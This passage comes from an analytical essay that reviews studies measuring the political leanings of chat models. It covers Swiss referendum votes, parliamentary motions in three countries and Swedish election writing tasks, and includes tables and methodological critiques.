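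Barmettler also ran a version with the full text of the official booklet, including the arguments for and against. If trade-offs made models cautious, this version should have produced more No votes. Most models barely changed, and their votes were 81 to 96 per cent consistent across the three amounts of information he tested. The exception was Grok, whose share of Yes votes rose from 6 to 25 per cent instead of falling. However, only seven votes switched, and Grok answered only 36 of the 48 questions in the full-text version.

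The different scales explain the general fall in agreement better than they explain the move to the centre. A model that leans slightly towards Yes and a party that leans slightly towards No have 75 per cent agreement on the questionnaire but none on a two-option ballot. If anything, the questionnaire's formula favours centrist parties, because their members give milder answers, so replacing it with a two-option vote shouldn't make those parties look closer to the model.

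A more serious worry is that the model may have already known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 closest, where the winning side got 55 per cent or less. Someone tossing a coin would do that well on the 13 closest about once in 600 attempts, and it is hard to see how a model could do it from a short summary without remembering some of the results.

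Barmettler argues that even a perfect memory wouldn't explain the move to the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. This argument fails if the model votes for the side that won, because its agreement with each party is then the share of votes in which that party was on the winning side. GPT-5.4 departed from the electorate only once, so its agreement with each party must be within a few points of the electorate's.

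Centrist parties may win more often, which would make a model that repeated past results look centrist. Schaub (2025) counted 11 national votes in *Jahresrückblick 2022*, a review of the year in Swiss party politics. The Centre, the Liberals and the Green Liberals were each on the winning side in seven, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the People's Party in six. But this gap is only 9 points, compared with 22 between the Centre and the Social Democrats in Barmettler's test, and it covers a single year.

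Barmettler checked whether models had memorised the results by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Command A matched 80 per cent of the earlier results and 75 per cent of the later ones, while Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 and 62.5 per cent. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes. Neither model matched the earlier results especially well, so the comparison reveals little about GPT-5.4. Memory is a weaker explanation for Grok, which matched only 60 per cent of the results. The cleanest test would use proposals that voters haven't decided yet.

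The results in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) contradict Barmettler's prediction that models will shift to the right on concrete proposals in any country. The researchers gave models 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They included only the part of each motion that proposed an action, to avoid persuasive language. The models answered "for" or "against", and in the Spanish test they could also abstain.

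In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing parties and least often with right-wing parties. The lean therefore persisted even when the models chose between Yes and No on specific proposals. The models were older and mostly small, including GPT-3.5 and several with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer ones may behave differently. A habit of answering "for" could also produce this result if left-wing parties supported more of the motions, just as Grok's No votes lowered its agreement with the Swiss left.

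Chen and colleagues then attributed each motion to every party in the parliament in turn, leaving the text unchanged. Attributing a motion to a right-wing party tended to reduce the models' support for it, most consistently with GPT-4o mini. A model's vote can therefore depend on which party is named as the proposer, and answers to a questionnaire without party names can't predict that effect.

### Writing about Sweden's election

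People ask chat models to write more often than they ask them to vote. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested how models write about political issues before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 proposals from three Swedish voting-advice questionnaires and added ten of their own. They combined each of the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks from *IssueBench*, including speeches, policy briefs and Instagram captions.

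Each combination came in three versions. One called the proposal a good idea, one called it a bad idea, and one was meant to be neutral. Six models each received 24,717 prompts and together wrote about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six categories: only supportive, mostly supportive, neutral or mixed, mostly opposed, only opposed, and refusal. The researchers set aside 540 texts for two people to code as a check, but published their results before that work was complete, so Flash's error rate is unknown. One of the six models whose texts it sorted, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also from the same family as Flash.

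To find out whether a stance held across tasks, Bruinsma and colleagues looked for issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category. These are the results for the neutral prompts:

| Model | Issues with a supportive majority | Issues with a neutral majority | Issues with no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
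| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

GPT was the most consistent model, mainly because it was so often neutral. For three of the others, about half the issues had no majority stance, so the kind of text a user asked for affected the stance. The models probably kept to one side more often than the table shows. If 40 per cent of the texts on an issue were only supportive and another 40 per cent were mostly supportive, the issue would count as having no majority, even though 80 per cent of the texts took the same side.

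The supportive majorities are poor evidence of what the models favour. Bruinsma and colleagues give an example of a neutral prompt that asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already assumes that it should. No model had a majority of opposed texts on any of the 107 issues, even though the list includes both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union.

The models' texts also usually matched the view stated in the prompt. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, 97 to 99 per cent of the texts opposed it, and when the prompt called it a good idea, 83 to 93 per cent supported it. A user who has already chosen a side will usually get a text for that side, whatever the model writes by default.

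### Where Grok departed from the others

A shared habit of supporting whatever the prompt proposes should affect all six models, so the differences between them are more informative than the levels. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from −2 (only opposed) to +2 (only supportive) and averaged the scores by issue. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
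|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The last two proposals help separate ideology from a habit of agreeing, because the conservative answer is no to a third legal gender and yes to repealing the existing law. Grok supported the first less and the second more than the other models did, so a stronger habit of agreeing can't explain its answers. The other five models, on average, supported both, which looks more like agreement with the prompt than a position on gender.

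Even on these issues, Grok's stance varied with the task. On a third legal gender, 12 of its 77 texts were supportive, 25 neutral and 37 opposed, and it refused three times. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, one of the researchers links Grok's texts to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views, but the study did not examine why Grok wrote what it did.

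### What a single score leaves out

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, using the average distance between a model's score and a party's position on the 97 questionnaire issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant, and they concluded that the models had no clear preference for any party. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots that took a candidate questionnaire in Denmark also came out close to the Danish Social Democrats.

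This distance measure makes a clear preference hard to find. The parties' positions were all −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from every party would be between 1 and 2. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whether left or right. The actual distances were also between 1 and 2, running from 1.45 to 1.92. Being closest to the Social Democrats may therefore partly reflect how strongly each party answered the questionnaires.

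Claude and Grok were almost equally far from the Social Democrats (1.48 and 1.49), but Grok was further than Claude from the Left Party (1.92 against 1.72) and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats (1.57 against 1.72). These distances capture only some of the difference between the two models, and a reader would need the scores for each issue to see that it was concentrated in migration, crime and gender. Similarly, Grok and Gemini had the same average in The Washington Post's test despite answering very differently.

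In the Swiss study, the questionnaire score was a good guide to how a new model would answer the same questionnaire, because all 66 models scored close together, but a poor guide to which party a model would vote with in a referendum. Neither the questionnaire nor the referendum votes would have helped much in predicting Grok's writing. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of 48 Swiss proposals, while on 50 of the 107 Swedish issues, at least half of Grok 4.3's texts only supported the proposal. The versions and countries differ, but if the No votes came from a general dislike of change, it should have appeared in the writing too.

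Grok's stances in Sweden seem to predict one another. Someone who knew that it was unusually supportive of deportation could have guessed that it would also be unusually supportive of long prison sentences and unusually opposed to a third legal gender. This is closer to Converse's constraint than the nearly unrelated positions on guns, policing and abortion in the American survey. But Bruinsma and colleagues singled out these issues because the models disagreed about them most, so they are likely to be dramatic examples. A fairer test would be to use Grok's texts on migration to predict what it writes on tax, schools and health care before reading those texts.
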